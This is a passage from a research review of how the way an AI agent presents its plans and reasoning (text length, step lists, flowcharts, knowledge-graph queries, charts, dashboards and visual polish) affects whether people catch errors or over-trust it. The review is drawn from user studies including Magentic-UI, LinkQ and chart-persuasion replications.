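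The long versions raised participants' confidence without improving their judgment, which should worry designers of agents. But these versions contained more reasons as well as more words, so the experiment doesn't show whether padding alone would have the same effect. Most participants also had no way to check the answers. On the multiple-choice questions, participants accepted the model's answer 82% of the time, and when they overrode it, they were right less often than the model was.

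A larger experiment with newer models suggests that whether reasoning is shown may matter more than how long it is. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025), 752 people decided whether to hire imaginary candidates, first alone and then again after seeing an AI's recommendation. One group saw no reasoning, another saw three lines of reasoning that led to the recommendation, and a third saw only the first of those lines.

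In the second half of the experiment, participants also had a rating of the candidate's personality, which they knew the AI lacked. They overruled the AI more often, as they should have, but still agreed with it 81.3% of the time when shown brief reasoning and 81.7% when shown extensive reasoning, compared with 77.3% when shown none. The rating improved their accuracy by 18.2 percentage points without reasoning, 16.2 with brief reasoning and 15.0 with extensive reasoning.

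Chen, Gao and Liang found that a reasonable-looking argument made people slightly less willing to use what they alone knew, and shortening the argument did not fix this. The situation is close to what happens with plans, since the user in the laptop charger example also knew something the agent didn't. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), the length of an assistant's answers did not predict how much it persuaded people either, although the answers differed only modestly in length.

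Visible reasoning isn't always harmful. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates, 25 per condition, science and mathematics problems too hard for most of them, with AI answers that were right half the time.

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
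| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Argument for the answer, written afterwards | 74.0% | 58.0% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points compared with the bare answer, and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. It helped people recognize good answers but not reject bad ones, and rejecting bad ones is what matters when a user's approval is the last check before an agent acts. These figures don't support the paper's description of full reasoning as persuasive but not informative, raising acceptance whether or not the answer is correct. That description fits the argument written afterwards somewhat better, since acceptance of wrong answers rose with it too, but a rise of four points in a group of 25 could easily be chance.

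*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests there may be an ideal length for catching errors. In the study, 24 professionals judged AI answers to critical-thinking questions. When the AI's conclusion was wrong, they judged it correctly an estimated 25% of the time for short answers, 54% for medium ones and 31% for long ones. But the researchers grouped the answers by length afterwards instead of writing each answer at three lengths. Only seven answers were wrong, two or three at each length, so one easy question could account for the higher score at medium length.

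In that study, Friedman and colleagues planted each error in the final conclusion and left the reasoning before it intact. Some participants noticed the error, but the researchers report that people often trusted the steps and deferred to the conclusion even when the two didn't match. A plan can fail the same way, with sensible steps that don't accomplish what the user asked for.

Length also affects what people like. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), Łajewska and Balog asked people which of two AI answers they found more trustworthy, and many chose the lower-quality one when it was clearer, more detailed or more actionable. A detailed plan may likewise win trust even if its details are wrong.

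### From worked problems to agents' plans

The solutions in the six-format experiment had about four steps each. Many agents' plans are not much longer. For example, the spreadsheet agent that Kumar and colleagues tested wrote at most seven one-sentence steps. In plans of this size, clearly separated steps probably make an error easier to locate, provided the error is visible in the text.

Annotators often disagree about which step caused a long agent run to fail. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), pairs of computer science graduate students examining the same run chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and their choices were more than 20 steps apart in 38.1% of cases. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) had three people examine each of 110 coding runs, and in 24 of those runs no two people agreed. The work is also slow. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), three annotators each spent between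 23 and 31 hours on a set of logs and were still uncertain about 15–30% of their answers. A localization rate of 95% on a four-step sum therefore doesn't show how well an ordinary user would find errors in a long trace, even if the interface numbers the steps clearly.

The errors also differ in what a reader needs to catch them. A reader can spot the mistake in "14 ÷ 4 = 3 taxis" from the page alone, but has to know the pick-up address or look it up to tell that it is wrong. The professionals in Ma and colleagues' study nearly always missed errors that they couldn't catch by reading alone, and there is little reason to think a better layout of the same words would have changed that. Layout could help if it put the evidence beside the claim, as the side panel with the original question did for the arithmetic students.

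It is less clear how step structure and length affect whether people notice missing steps. The researchers in the six-format experiment planted only wrong calculations and false premises, not omissions. A short outline might expose a missing step, as it seems to have done for the business users whose AI tried only one price. But the currency plan in He and colleagues' experiment was also a clear outline, and most people trusted it even though it was missing a main step.

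Finally, participants in the error-finding studies knew they were looking for errors, and they encountered many. Someone who approves an agent's plans all day, when most of those plans are sound, will probably check less carefully. The localization rates are therefore best read as how often people can locate errors in a given layout when they are trying to.

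## Flowcharts and graphs of an agent's steps

An agent's interface can also show the steps as a flowchart or node-link graph, in which each box (a node) usually stands for a step and each arrow or line (an edge) connects two steps. The user can see the whole sequence at a glance, but several studies suggest that people who find the sequence sensible may overlook errors inside the steps.

### What a graph keeps and what it leaves out

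An arrow between two steps can mean that the second ran after the first, or that the second used something the first produced. *GRADE* (2026) compares graphs of agent runs by which of these relations they record. It notes that a data-lineage graph has no arrow between two steps that ran in sequence but exchanged nothing. A flowchart of the same run would normally have one.

Take a task that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave their participants, simplified here and with made-up prices. A family of two adults and one child wants to know how much annual aquarium passes would save them over four visits. A day ticket costs $40 for an adult and $30 for the child, and the passes cost $300 in total. The agent's flowchart might look like this:

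Look up ticket prices → Work out the cost of four visits → Look up pass prices → Subtract → Report the saving

Four visits cost 4 × (40 + 40 + 30) = $440, so the family would save $140. Now suppose the agent can't find the child's price and guesses $20. It gets 4 × (40 + 40 + 20) = $400 and reports a saving of $100. The flowchart is the same, and its steps are still sensible and in the right order. The error is inside the first box, whose label doesn't show that the agent guessed the price.

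A dependency graph of this run would have no arrow between the ticket prices and the pass prices, because the pass prices don't depend on the ticket prices. Both branches would lead to the subtraction. The graph wouldn't reveal the guess, but once someone had found the mistake, the arrows leading from the ticket prices would show which results are wrong (the cost of the visits and the saving) and which are still good (the pass prices).

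Graphs of long runs leave out far more. *Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) describes a tool that turns coding agents' logs into graphs. Across 3,973 runs, the average log had 35,664 lines, while the average graph had about 35 nodes and 50 edges. The tool merges repeated actions into one node, so a user can see at once that the agent kept looping. The user has to click on a step's node to see what the agent thought, did and saw.

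### What people missed in Magentic-UI's ordinary trace

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues started with Magentic-UI's existing trace. Twelve employees of a large technology company, all familiar with agents but new to Magentic-UI, ran three tasks at the same time. They could edit the plans, take over the browser and try again.

One of nine completed attempts to order a pizza went wrong, as did five of ten attempts to collect a website's tuna appetizers. Ten of the twelve completed attempts at the aquarium task ended in a wrong answer, most often because the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it, which happened in six cases. Only three participants noticed the estimate, and none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price. Two people noticed this assumption, one because the agent asked and the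 other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed a log entry that the agent had added three items to the cart, although the cart held only two.

The ten-out-of-twelve figure measures the person and the agent together, not how often people overlook errors, because some participants saw a problem but couldn't get the agent to fix it. Participants were also dividing their attention among three tasks. They all used the same display, so the study can't show how much of the failure was due to the trace. But nine of the twelve complained that the text, screenshots or plans were too long, repetitive or hard to understand, and one asked for a flow diagram of the steps.

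### A flowchart against two other summaries

In their second study, the researchers tried such a diagram. Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, imagined that they had given Magentic-UI a task and come back to find it finished. They judged whether its answer was correct, using three kinds of summary:

- a flowchart, with the main actions as nodes in the order they happened and a frame around any actions the agent repeated for several items;
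- a short cited text that described the answer and the route to it, with underlined words that linked to the evidence;
- a list of requirements and assumptions, with a check mark beside each requirement the agent had met and a note of choices that affected the answer, such as assuming that museum members would bring no guests.

In all three, users could click to open screenshots with the relevant passages highlighted, and the full trace was always on screen. Flowchart users could therefore still reach the details, but they had to look for them.

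Participants saw three results with each summary, two wrong and one right. They could answer "yes", "no" or "insufficient information", and the researchers counted "insufficient information" as correct for some tasks. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Flowchart | Cited text | Requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong results judged correctly | 39% (9/23) | 52% (12/23) | 65% (15/23) |
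| Right results judged correctly | 92% (11/12) | 83% (10/12) | 100% (12/12) |
| All results judged correctly | 57% | 63% | 77% |
| Average time per result | 6 min 31 s | 6 min 30 s | 8 min 45 s |
| Average rank for preference (1 = best) | 2.75 | 2.17 | 2.08 |
| Average rank for help with checking | 3.25 | 2.50 | 2.25 |

With the flowchart, people recognized nearly every right result but misjudged more than half of the wrong ones. They did better on both with the requirements list, so the list didn't simply make them more suspicious. They also took about a third longer with the list, although the times include thinking aloud and typing an explanation. Participants went back to the full trace eight times with the list, four times with the flowchart and twice with the cited text, so some of their accuracy with the list may have come from checking the trace.

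Participants liked the ordinary trace least (average rank 3.00) but considered it the most helpful for checking (2.00) because it had the most detail. Every display was at least one participant's favorite and another's least favorite, but nobody ranked the flowchart first for checking.

These results fit the idea that a picture of the process encourages people to accept wrong answers, but the evidence is weak. Each display had its own tasks, and its figure for wrong results comes from only two of them. If the flowchart's tasks contained the subtlest errors, that alone would make the flowchart look bad. Even if the tasks were equally hard, the difference between 9 of 23 correct answers with the flowchart and 15 of 23 with the list is very uncertain. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from 2 percentage points in favor of the flowchart to 49 in favor of the list.

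The researchers also made all the displays by hand and followed the trace's own account, even where that account was false. Software that generates flowcharts automatically would add mistakes of its own. (They later tested a redesigned requirements list in a controlled experiment, which belongs with checklists and citations.)

### Trust in a reasonable-looking process

Participants' written explanations of their decisions are more informative than their scores. Six of the twelve justified accepting a wrong result by saying that the process seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable". Another found the steps logical and concluded that the answer was right. Four people cited the presence of evidence in the display. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues don't count these explanations separately for each display, so the effect can't be attributed to the flowchart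 alone. Any account of the steps might have the same effect.

It is reasonable to judge an answer by the steps that led to it, because bad steps often lead to a bad answer. Some participants found errors this way. One saw that the agent had never read the reviews to check whether the reviewers had children, which the task required. But good steps are only weak evidence of a good answer. In the aquarium example, an agent that finds the child's price and an agent that guesses it follow the same steps, so the user can't tell from the steps whether the price was a guess. One participant thought the flowchart could reveal an error only if a whole step rested on a wrong assumption. Another preferred the requirements list because it showed what the agent couldn't find, while the other two displays suggested unjustified confidence.

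In *The Role of Visualization in LLM-Assisted Knowledge Graph Systems*, Li, Appleby and colleagues (2025) observed similar reasoning in a situation closer to plan approval. Their system, LinkQ, answers questions from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as entities connected by relations. A language model turns the user's question into a formal query, which the user can inspect before running. The query is in effect a small unverified plan, since it specifies where to start in the database and which connections to follow.

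LinkQ has five visual aids:

- a diagram of the stage the system has reached;
- the text of the query, with an explanation;
- a table describing the entities and relations in the query;
- a graph of the query's structure;
- a graph of the results.

The researchers designed these aids to help users judge whether the queries and answers were right. They tested LinkQ with 14 practitioners who had worked with both knowledge graphs and language models, and included some questions that LinkQ tended to get wrong. Although the researchers also added warning icons and told all the participants in advance that LinkQ would sometimes be wrong, participants still often trusted wrong answers.

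People who knew knowledge graphs well studied the query graph and generally believed the result if the graph matched their own idea of how to find the answer. Before running the query, one of them was already sure the answer would be right.

But a query can have the right structure and still have the wrong content. One question was which member of the Black Eyed Peas was in the film *Poseidon*. A good query looks for a person connected to both the band and the film. If the model picks another entry called "Poseidon", the graph has the same shape and may have the same labels. One participant wanted to see all the entries called "Poseidon" that the model had chosen from. A careful user might catch this kind of mistake in the table, which describes each entry, but not in the graph.

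Li and colleagues suspect that the stage diagram, which was the participants' favorite, caused the most over-trust. The diagram highlights each stage, such as exploring the database or writing the query, as LinkQ reaches it. This shows the user that the system is following its procedure, but the diagram would look much the same whether the query was right or wrong. Some participants explained away odd results. When LinkQ returned *Gladiator* as the best picture of 2023, one participant thought the film was old but wondered whether the recent sequel might explain the answer.

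All participants had all five aids, so the study can't separate the effect of the graphs from the effects of the model's fluent summaries or people's trust in the database behind the answers. The researchers blame the diagrams based on what participants said while working, and they don't report how many wrong answers people accepted. Three of the 14 participants had also helped with the early design of LinkQ.

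### Why people still want to see the process

Leaving out the process causes other problems. In the second Magentic-UI study, one participant said of the requirements list that the "context is very torn apart". Another had trouble when the cited text presented the steps out of order. If an early step is wrong, everything that depends on it is suspect. An accurate flowchart shows these dependencies, which are hard to work out when the steps are out of order.

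In the LinkQ study, experts inspected the query graphs closely and took more care with a specialized cybersecurity database than with a general one. The graphs let them check the queries, though not completely. Participants with little knowledge-graph experience never looked at a query before running it, and one would have been happy with just an answer and a source. A graph may therefore help mainly people who already know how the task should be done. Users of general-purpose agents often lack that knowledge, especially if that is why they are using an agent.

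### Experiments that compare graphs with text

None of the studies below asked people to approve the same agent's plan as both a list and a flowchart. The experiment by Zhou and colleagues comes closest to testing how format affects error finding. Its fourth layout showed the solution to an arithmetic problem as a graph, and students found the faulty step 85.2% of the time, about 19 percentage points more often than with ordinary text and 6 points more often than when they saw one step at a time. They were also about seven seconds faster per problem than with ordinary text, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

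The graph itself probably didn't cause the whole improvement. It came with the same side panel and other aids as the step-at-a-time layout. Students were also not significantly more accurate at judging solutions right or wrong with the graph than with the step-at-a-time or code layouts.

The graph may have done well here because its nodes contained the quantities, with a written explanation underneath, so the student could see the mistake on the screen. The nodes in the Magentic-UI flowchart mostly named actions, and users had to click to see the evidence. This would explain why one graph helped and the other apparently didn't, but it's only a guess because the two studies differ in many other ways.

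Graphs have a much clearer advantage for questions about the structure of a run. Jyu and colleagues had five people search sets of 25 coding runs, first with a text log viewer and then with the graph tool. The tasks included finding a run in which the agent repeated a command at least 20 times and one in which it got stuck in at least two loops. Participants had ten minutes for each set of five tasks. Together they gave 2 correct answers out of 25 with the text viewer and 21 out of 25 with the graph tool.

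This is a large difference, but the tasks suited the graph. One task was to find an unusually long thought, and the graph uses arrowhead size to show how long each thought is. Everyone also used the graph after practicing the same kinds of search on the text. No task required participants to judge whether a step was correct. A loop in the graph can be a sign that an agent is in trouble, but the agent that guesses a ticket price doesn't produce one.

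Graphs may also make people more willing to hand a task over to an AI. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026) gave 56 people, mostly computer science and engineering students, seven questions about short videos. Everyone saw the AI's answers as text, and half also got an editable graph of what happened in the video. After each answer, participants said whether they would reject the AI's help on a similar task, use it but check the result, or delegate the task fully.

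People with the graph chose to delegate more, even after the researchers adjusted for their trust in the system. The graph had no reliable effect on how well people's trust matched their willingness to delegate, but that match is a poor measure of calibrated trust because it compares two stated attitudes and ignores whether the AI's answers were right. The groups were also small and uneven, and the researchers didn't assign people to them purely at random. The result is a reason to test whether graphs encourage people to delegate too much, but it doesn't show that they do.

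Much of the other recent evidence consists of ratings. In *Graph of Trace* (2026), experts rated a live graph of a scientific agent's work 4.43 on average for interpretability, and rated raw dialogue, logs and code 2.51 for usability. These scores measure different qualities, so the gap between them doesn't measure improvement. Users of the tool in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), which displays a model's reasoning visually, rated it 6.25 on average for locating faulty steps. In *CogInstrument* (2026), people working on planning tasks said that a graph made it easier to see how their ideas depended on each other (a median of 6.5, against 3 without it). These ratings show that people find graphs helpful. But in the second Magentic-UI study, half of the participants called the agent's process reasonable when they accepted a wrong answer, so a good impression of the process doesn't show that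 people are catching errors.

A graph can also show directions that an agent postponed or ruled out, which an ordinary flowchart omits. *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tree of a research agent's run that includes these directions and the agent's reasons. Fourteen researchers reported that they understood the agent's decisions better, and with less effort, with this tool than with a standard workspace of chat and files. Both versions gave access to the full transcript, which makes the comparison fairer than most, but the tool also had other new features, such as tables and timelines of the agent's findings.

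Adding more to a graph can make it harder to read. In interviews for *Graphionale* (2026), which studies graphs of a language model's reasons, participants complained that nodes containing full sentences felt like reading the text again. They found crowded diagrams exhausting and preferred structured text in those cases. They asked for keywords instead of sentences, with details available on demand. That would make the graph quicker to scan, but it would also hide the ticket price and any note that the agent had guessed it. The user would then have to open the right node to find the error, which people don't always do. In the second Magentic-UI study, at least five of the twelve participants failed to look at all the screenshots when a claim had more than one.

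## Charts and dashboards

An agent can also present a proposal as a chart, or as a dashboard that combines charts, tables and filters on one screen. Suppose a factory manager wants to stop a machine for maintenance on the day it uses the least electricity. The agent proposes Sunday and shows a bar chart of last week's use in kilowatt-hours (the numbers are made up):

| Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
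|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 | 395 | 402 | 388 | 405 | 240 | 0 |

The right answer was Saturday. The meter had failed on Sunday, and the agent treated the missing reading as zero, although the machine ran that day much as it does on weekdays.

The manager might believe the proposal because a chart looks like the product of careful analysis, whatever it displays. She might also believe it because the chart makes the gap between Sunday and the other days easy to see. That would be a good reason if the numbers were right, but here they are wrong, and the clear display makes the mistake more convincing. Or the chart might help her check the proposal, for instance by marking Sunday's reading as missing or letting her open the meter's records. The evidence for each of these three effects is quite different, though the effects are easy to confuse.

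### Tal and Wansink's bar charts

The best-known evidence that charts persuade merely by being present comes from Aner Tal and Brian Wansink's 2014 experiments at Cornell University, which Tal describes in *Looks like science must be true* (The Jury Expert, 2015). Sixty-one people online read that a new drug had reduced the occurrence of the common cold from 87% to 47%, and about half of them also saw the two numbers as a bar chart. Among those who saw the chart, 97% said the drug would reduce illness, compared with 68% of those who only read the text. The chart group rated the drug's effectiveness at 6.83 on a scale from 1 to 9, and the text-only group rated it at 6.12.

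In a second experiment, with 56 students, those who saw a chart rated the drug at 5.75, and those who didn't rated it at 4.66. The chart had a stronger effect on students who said they believed in science, which Tal and Wansink took as a sign that charts make a claim seem scientific. Starting the vertical axis at 50% instead of zero made no difference, although it makes the drug look more effective. Tal also reports a later study of 111 people by the same laboratory, in which one version of the chart raised effectiveness ratings from 6.18 to 7.18.

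These samples are small. The 97% is 28 of 29 people and the 68% is 21 of 31, and a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference is 9 to 47 percentage points.

The conclusion also depends on the chart giving readers no new information. Tal and Wansink tested this by later asking the students by what percentage the drug had reduced illness, and those who had seen a chart did no better than the others. But as Dragicevic and Jansen point out in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?* (2017), the answer was the only round number in the text, so a student could remember it without understanding what it meant. A chart can make the same facts easier to take in, so the students who saw one may have had a better idea of how well the drug worked, and therefore a good reason to rate it higher.

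Dragicevic and Jansen repeated the experiments four times, with a total of 623 people, and added a test of understanding. Participants imagined 20 people who would all catch a cold without the drug, and estimated how many would still catch one if they took it. If the drug cuts the rate of colds from 87% to 47%, the answer is 20 × 47/87, or about 11. The last column of the table gives the average error with the chart divided by the average error without it, so a value below 1 means people with the chart were more accurate on average.

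| Replication | Participants | Illness without and with the drug | Effect of the chart on belief in the drug | Ratio of errors (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123, from many countries | 87% and 47% | None found | 0.65 (0.44–0.98) |
| 2 | 164, same website | 83% and 63% | None found | 0.91 (0.63–1.35) |
| 3 | 176, same website | 83% and 63% | None found | 0.78 (0.55–1.08) |
| 4 | 160, from the United States | 83% and 63% | Lower belief | 0.97 (0.69–1.42) |

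The chart didn't increase belief in the drug in any of the four experiments, and it reduced belief in the last one. Dragicevic and Jansen wonder whether the label "Control" under one bar reminded people that the numbers came from a clinical trial, which might have had too few patients or other flaws. This is a guess, since none of the few participants who later explained their answers mentioned the chart.

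The replications differ from the original studies mainly in how people reacted to the text alone. In the first replication, 90% of people who saw no chart already said that the drug reduced illness, so a chart could have raised that figure by ten percentage points at most. This ceiling doesn't explain the later replications, which used a nine-point scale. In the second, the average rating without a chart was about 6.5, which left plenty of room for an increase. Dragicevic and Jansen have no explanation for the difference. The chart's effect may depend on conditions that Tal and Wansink didn't describe, or their small studies may have overestimated it.

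Wansink's record is another reason for caution. By March 2018 journals had retracted several of his papers, though not this one, according to Discover's *Three Years Later, Coauthor of "Blinded with Science" Paper Has Made Some Ironic Retractions* (2018). Later that year Cornell found that he had committed scientific misconduct. This doesn't show that anything was wrong with Tal's data. Tal told Discover that he had designed, run and analyzed the study himself, and that another researcher had reanalyzed one of the data sets and found the same results. The failed replications are a better reason to doubt the effect, because a reanalysis can confirm the calculations but can't show whether the result would appear again with new people.

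### Brain images

A similar claim about brain images has had a similar history. McCabe and Castel (2008) wrote fictional news articles about brain research and paired each with a brain image, a bar graph of the main results or no picture. According to Lumen Learning's *The Replication Crisis*, 156 students each read three articles, one in each format, and rated how much scientific sense they made. Each article appeared about equally often in each format, so a well-written article couldn't give one format an advantage. McCabe and Castel found that brain images made the articles more credible.

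In *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013) report that they tried to build on the finding that a brain image makes accompanying information more credible, but failed. They then ran ten replication experiments with nearly 2,000 people and combined their data with the original study's. They concluded that a brain image had little or no influence on credibility.

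The persuasive effect of neuroscience language has held up better than that of brain images. In an earlier study that Tal describes, irrelevant phrases such as "Brain scans indicate" made explanations of psychological phenomena more convincing, but only when the explanations were poor. BPS Research Digest's *Are we now blasé about brain scans?* (2013) reports that a similar finding did replicate, and suggests that the brain images may have added nothing because the article they accompanied already contained persuasive neuroscience language. The researcher Cayce Hook, quoted by the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, similarly says that neuroscience may persuade people, but "this is not necessarily a property of brain images themselves."

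If the same is true of agents' proposals, the words beside a chart may matter more than the chart. A caption such as "based on 12 months of sensor data" might reassure the factory manager more than the bars do, although it doesn't show whether Sunday's reading is real. This extrapolates from articles about the brain and would need its own test.

### Understanding the numbers

The evidence that charts inform people is somewhat better, though still weak for charts as simple as these. Dragicevic and Jansen combined their four experiments and found that the chart had probably improved understanding a little. But only the first experiment gave a clear result, and its text spelled out every number in words, which probably made the text harder to use. In the other three, people without a chart also saw the two percentages as numerals, and the chart's advantage was small enough to be due to chance.

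The chart helped people understand the numbers but didn't make them believe in the drug more. In the first replication, some people guessed too high and others too low. The chart reduced the typical error, but because it corrected mistakes in both directions, the average answer barely changed, from 9.2 without the chart to 9.1 with it.

This is good for calibrated trust as long as the numbers are right, which participants in the test of understanding were told to assume. The factory manager can't assume this, and a chart that makes Sunday's figure of zero easier to grasp helps her understand a false number.

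Charts may be more persuasive when the data mean more to the reader. Dragicevic and Jansen cite an experiment by Pandey and colleagues in which charts were more persuasive than tables for people who were neutral or already sympathetic to the message, while tables worked better on people who initially opposed it. Pandey and colleagues couldn't tell whether the charts persuaded people by informing them or by their appearance, so the result is evidence that charts can persuade, but not that their mere presence is enough.

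Charts and tables are also good for different kinds of checking. According to Dragicevic and Jansen, researchers now generally agree that tables are best for reading exact values, while charts are usually better for estimates and comparisons. In the factory example, a bar of zero height stands out, and an alert manager might ask how a running machine could use no electricity. If the agent had instead copied Thursday's 388 as 338, the bar would look normal, and the manager would have to compare the number with the meter's record, which is easier with a table.

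An agent that draws a chart chooses which measure to show, and the user normally sees only that version. In a reply to Tal's article in The Jury Expert, a courtroom advocate redrew the drug chart to show the people who stayed healthy instead of those who fell ill. The healthy share rises from 13% to 53%, so the data that Tal presented as a 40% drop in illness become "300% healthier". Nobody tested the redrawn chart.

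### Dashboards compared with chatbots

A dashboard keeps the data on the screen, so the user can compare several values at once instead of scrolling back through a conversation. This might make a proposal easier to check. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* makes a similar argument and reports an experiment with 134 managers from manufacturing and related industries, 64 of whom used a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o and 70 of whom used a dashboard. Both interfaces gave access to the same year of simulated machine data.

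The first task was to find the day with the lowest consumption, as in the factory example. The second task required people to combine more information, and the third required even more. The table shows accuracy as estimated scores, given as a percentage of the maximum.

| | Accuracy, chatbot | Accuracy, dashboard | Time, chatbot | Time, dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 (simplest) | 93% | 86% | 81 s | 118 s |
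| Task 2 | 87% | 83% | 209 s | 181 s |
| Task 3 (hardest) | 47% | 50% | 380 s | 339 s |

The chatbot was clearly faster on the simplest task, but not on the others. Some of its speed may have come from copying, since 29 of the 64 chatbot users pasted in at least part of a task's wording and finished about a minute sooner on average than those who didn't.

Across all three tasks, accuracy was 2.6 percentage points higher with the chatbot than with the dashboard (95% interval −1.2 to 6.4). The researchers warn that this doesn't prove the two are equally good. They also note that tasks 2 and 3 had no single right answer, so a manager could score low after making a reasonable decision that the scoring didn't recognize.

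People found the chatbot less demanding to use, but this advantage shrank as the tasks got harder. The researchers estimated that the chatbot was still less demanding for the hardest task, although the paper's discussion describes the advantage as disappearing.

The researchers measured intended reliance, not trust or how easy people thought the information was to verify. After each task, the managers rated how likely they were to act on the information from the interface alone, after a colleague's second opinion, or after checking it with another analytical tool. The interfaces differed reliably only on the last question, where chatbot users were more willing to act than dashboard users (p = .009). The researchers suggest that outside verification matters more for a chatbot, which is plausible, but they wrote the questions for this study and treat the result as exploratory.

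The main difficulty in applying this experiment to how people check proposals is that the dashboard contained no AI. Its users worked out their own answers from the data, while chatbot users could ask for an answer. The experiment therefore compares two ways of reaching a decision rather than two ways of displaying the same proposal. Managers may also have accepted wrong answers from the chatbot, but the accuracy scores don't separate the chatbot's mistakes from the managers' own.

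Wild's master's thesis *Interaction Matters* (2026) comes closer to keeping the proposal the same. Thirty-six people each planned a one-day trip with a chatbot and another with a graphical interface, and the same software generated the itineraries for both. Trust and the sense of control were higher after using either interface than before. The difference between the interfaces was not statistically significant for trust (p = .62) or control (p = .44).

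This doesn't prove that the interfaces had the same effect. A p-value of .62 means that if they did, about 62% of such experiments would show a difference at least as large as the one observed, not that there is a 62% chance they are equal. If the figure comes from an ordinary paired t-test, the average difference was about 0.08 standard deviations of the differences between each person's two scores. The 95% interval then runs from about 0.25 standard deviations in favor of one interface to 0.4 in favor of the other, so a modest difference in either direction remains possible.

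To show that two displays are equal for practical purposes, researchers decide how large a difference would matter, then test whether the data rule out a difference that large. If the smallest difference that mattered were 0.2 standard deviations, they would need over 200 people instead of 36.

Even a larger version of Wild's experiment would provide little evidence about how a plan should look. The thesis describes one itinerary page in addition to the two interfaces, so the interfaces seem to have differed mainly in how people told the system what they wanted.

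### Maps of proposed routes

To isolate how a chart or dashboard affects over-trust and error finding, an experiment would need to show people the same AI proposals with and without the display, and some of the proposals would need to contain known errors. None of the experiments described so far did this. A US Army study didn't either, but it tested how much detail people need when software presents possible routes on a map.

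In *The Effect of Information Level on Human-Agent Interaction for Route Planning* (Wright, Boyce and colleagues, 2015), 60 people in each of two experiments guided a simulated team of soldiers through a town. At each of ten points, they chose among three routes. One group saw only a map with the routes in green, yellow or red. A second group also saw the resources each route would use, as text and as a bar graph. A third group saw all of this and another graph predicting resource use for the whole mission.

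In the first experiment, people had to save enough of the soldiers' energy, and everyone succeeded. In the second, they also had to manage a robot's battery and fuel. Of the 20 people who had only the map, 4 finished with too little battery and 8 with too little fuel, which makes 12 people if nobody ran low on both. Of the 40 people who had more information, 8 ran low on battery or fuel. The two groups with more information also took longer, spending an average of 158 and 183 seconds in total on their decisions, compared with 92 seconds for people who had only the map.

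This is fairly good evidence that a colored map was not enough for the harder task. The groups that got the graphs also got the exact figures in text, so the result doesn't show that graphs work better than text. The colors combined different quantities, so red could mean that a route took a lot of energy, a long time or both. As Wright and colleagues describe it, the color scheme also left out the robot's battery and fuel, which the graphs included.

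People didn't always use the extra information. In the second experiment, people with the most information showed no clear preference for any one source. Many of those who failed said they had relied on sources unsuited to the task, such as the route colors. Wright and colleagues expected trust to rise with the amount of information, but don't report a direct comparison of trust between the displays.

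Many dashboards use a single green or red label to summarize a proposal's cost, timing and risk. A user who sees only the label can't tell which of these the agent got wrong.

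## Finished-looking output and the model's part in producing it

Visual finish is how complete and professional something looks. A plan with a bold title, even spacing and clear headings has more of it than the same plan scribbled on an envelope. People have good reason to take finish as a sign of progress. An architect who draws by hand usually sketches first and makes a neat drawing only once the design is fairly settled, because a neat drawing takes hours to redo. A client who sees the neat drawing can reasonably assume the architect has made most of the decisions.

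Language models can format text with almost no extra work, so a polished plan is no longer a sign of careful preparation. An agent's first guess at a shuttle timetable can have the same headings and columns as a timetable copied from the operator's website.

### Sketches and polished drawings

For *Assessing the Effect of Non-Photorealistic Rendered Images in CAD*, Schumann, Strothotte and colleagues (1996) sent a questionnaire to about 150 architects and architecture students in Germany, and 54 answered. It showed one design in three styles: a precise line drawing, a shaded image and a pencil-like sketch. Software made all three from the same three-dimensional model, so only the style differed.

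The main results come from the two thirds of participants who regularly used design software. In this group, 53% would show a client the sketch as a first draft, but only 8% would use it for the final presentation. Those who chose it for the draft generally said it made clear that the design was preliminary. When asked how they would make changes, 69% said they would draw directly on the sketch, compared with 33% for the shaded image. They rated the precise line drawing as the clearest and easiest to understand, so the sketch encouraged changes but was less clear.

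These are statements about what people would do. Nobody in the study changed a design or looked for a mistake in one.

Yeung, Plimmer and colleagues (2008), in *Effect of Fidelity in Diagram Presentation*, tested how a form's degree of finish affects people's review of it. They designed five web forms, planted 22 errors in each, and made every form in several degrees of finish, from a hand-drawn version with wobbly lines and handwriting to one with straight lines, exact alignment and Times New Roman. Thirty students each reviewed all five forms, one at each level of finish, with hand-drawn versions both on paper and on a tablet computer. They had up to 12 minutes to improve each form.

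The students corrected fewer planted errors the more finished the version looked. They corrected the most on paper, and on the tablet they corrected significantly fewer in the most polished version than in the hand-drawn one. Yet 17 of the 30 students liked the most polished version best, and 20 liked the hand-drawn tablet version least.

This is the most direct evidence that people leave more errors in place when work looks finished, though it doesn't show that they failed to see them. The students made fewer changes of every kind to the polished forms, so some may have noticed a problem and been reluctant to spoil a tidy page. In either case, someone approving an agent's plan would leave the error in. Yeung and colleagues also found that the number of changes varied somewhat among the five forms, although the downward trend was still clear.

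Other experiments found smaller effects or none. Yeung and colleagues cite one by Walker and colleagues in which people found about as many usability problems with rough prototypes as with polished ones. *On the effect of visual refinement upon user feedback* (2011) compared two videos of a product in use, one showing a refined product and the other a rough, sketchy version. The number and type of comments didn't differ significantly between the videos.

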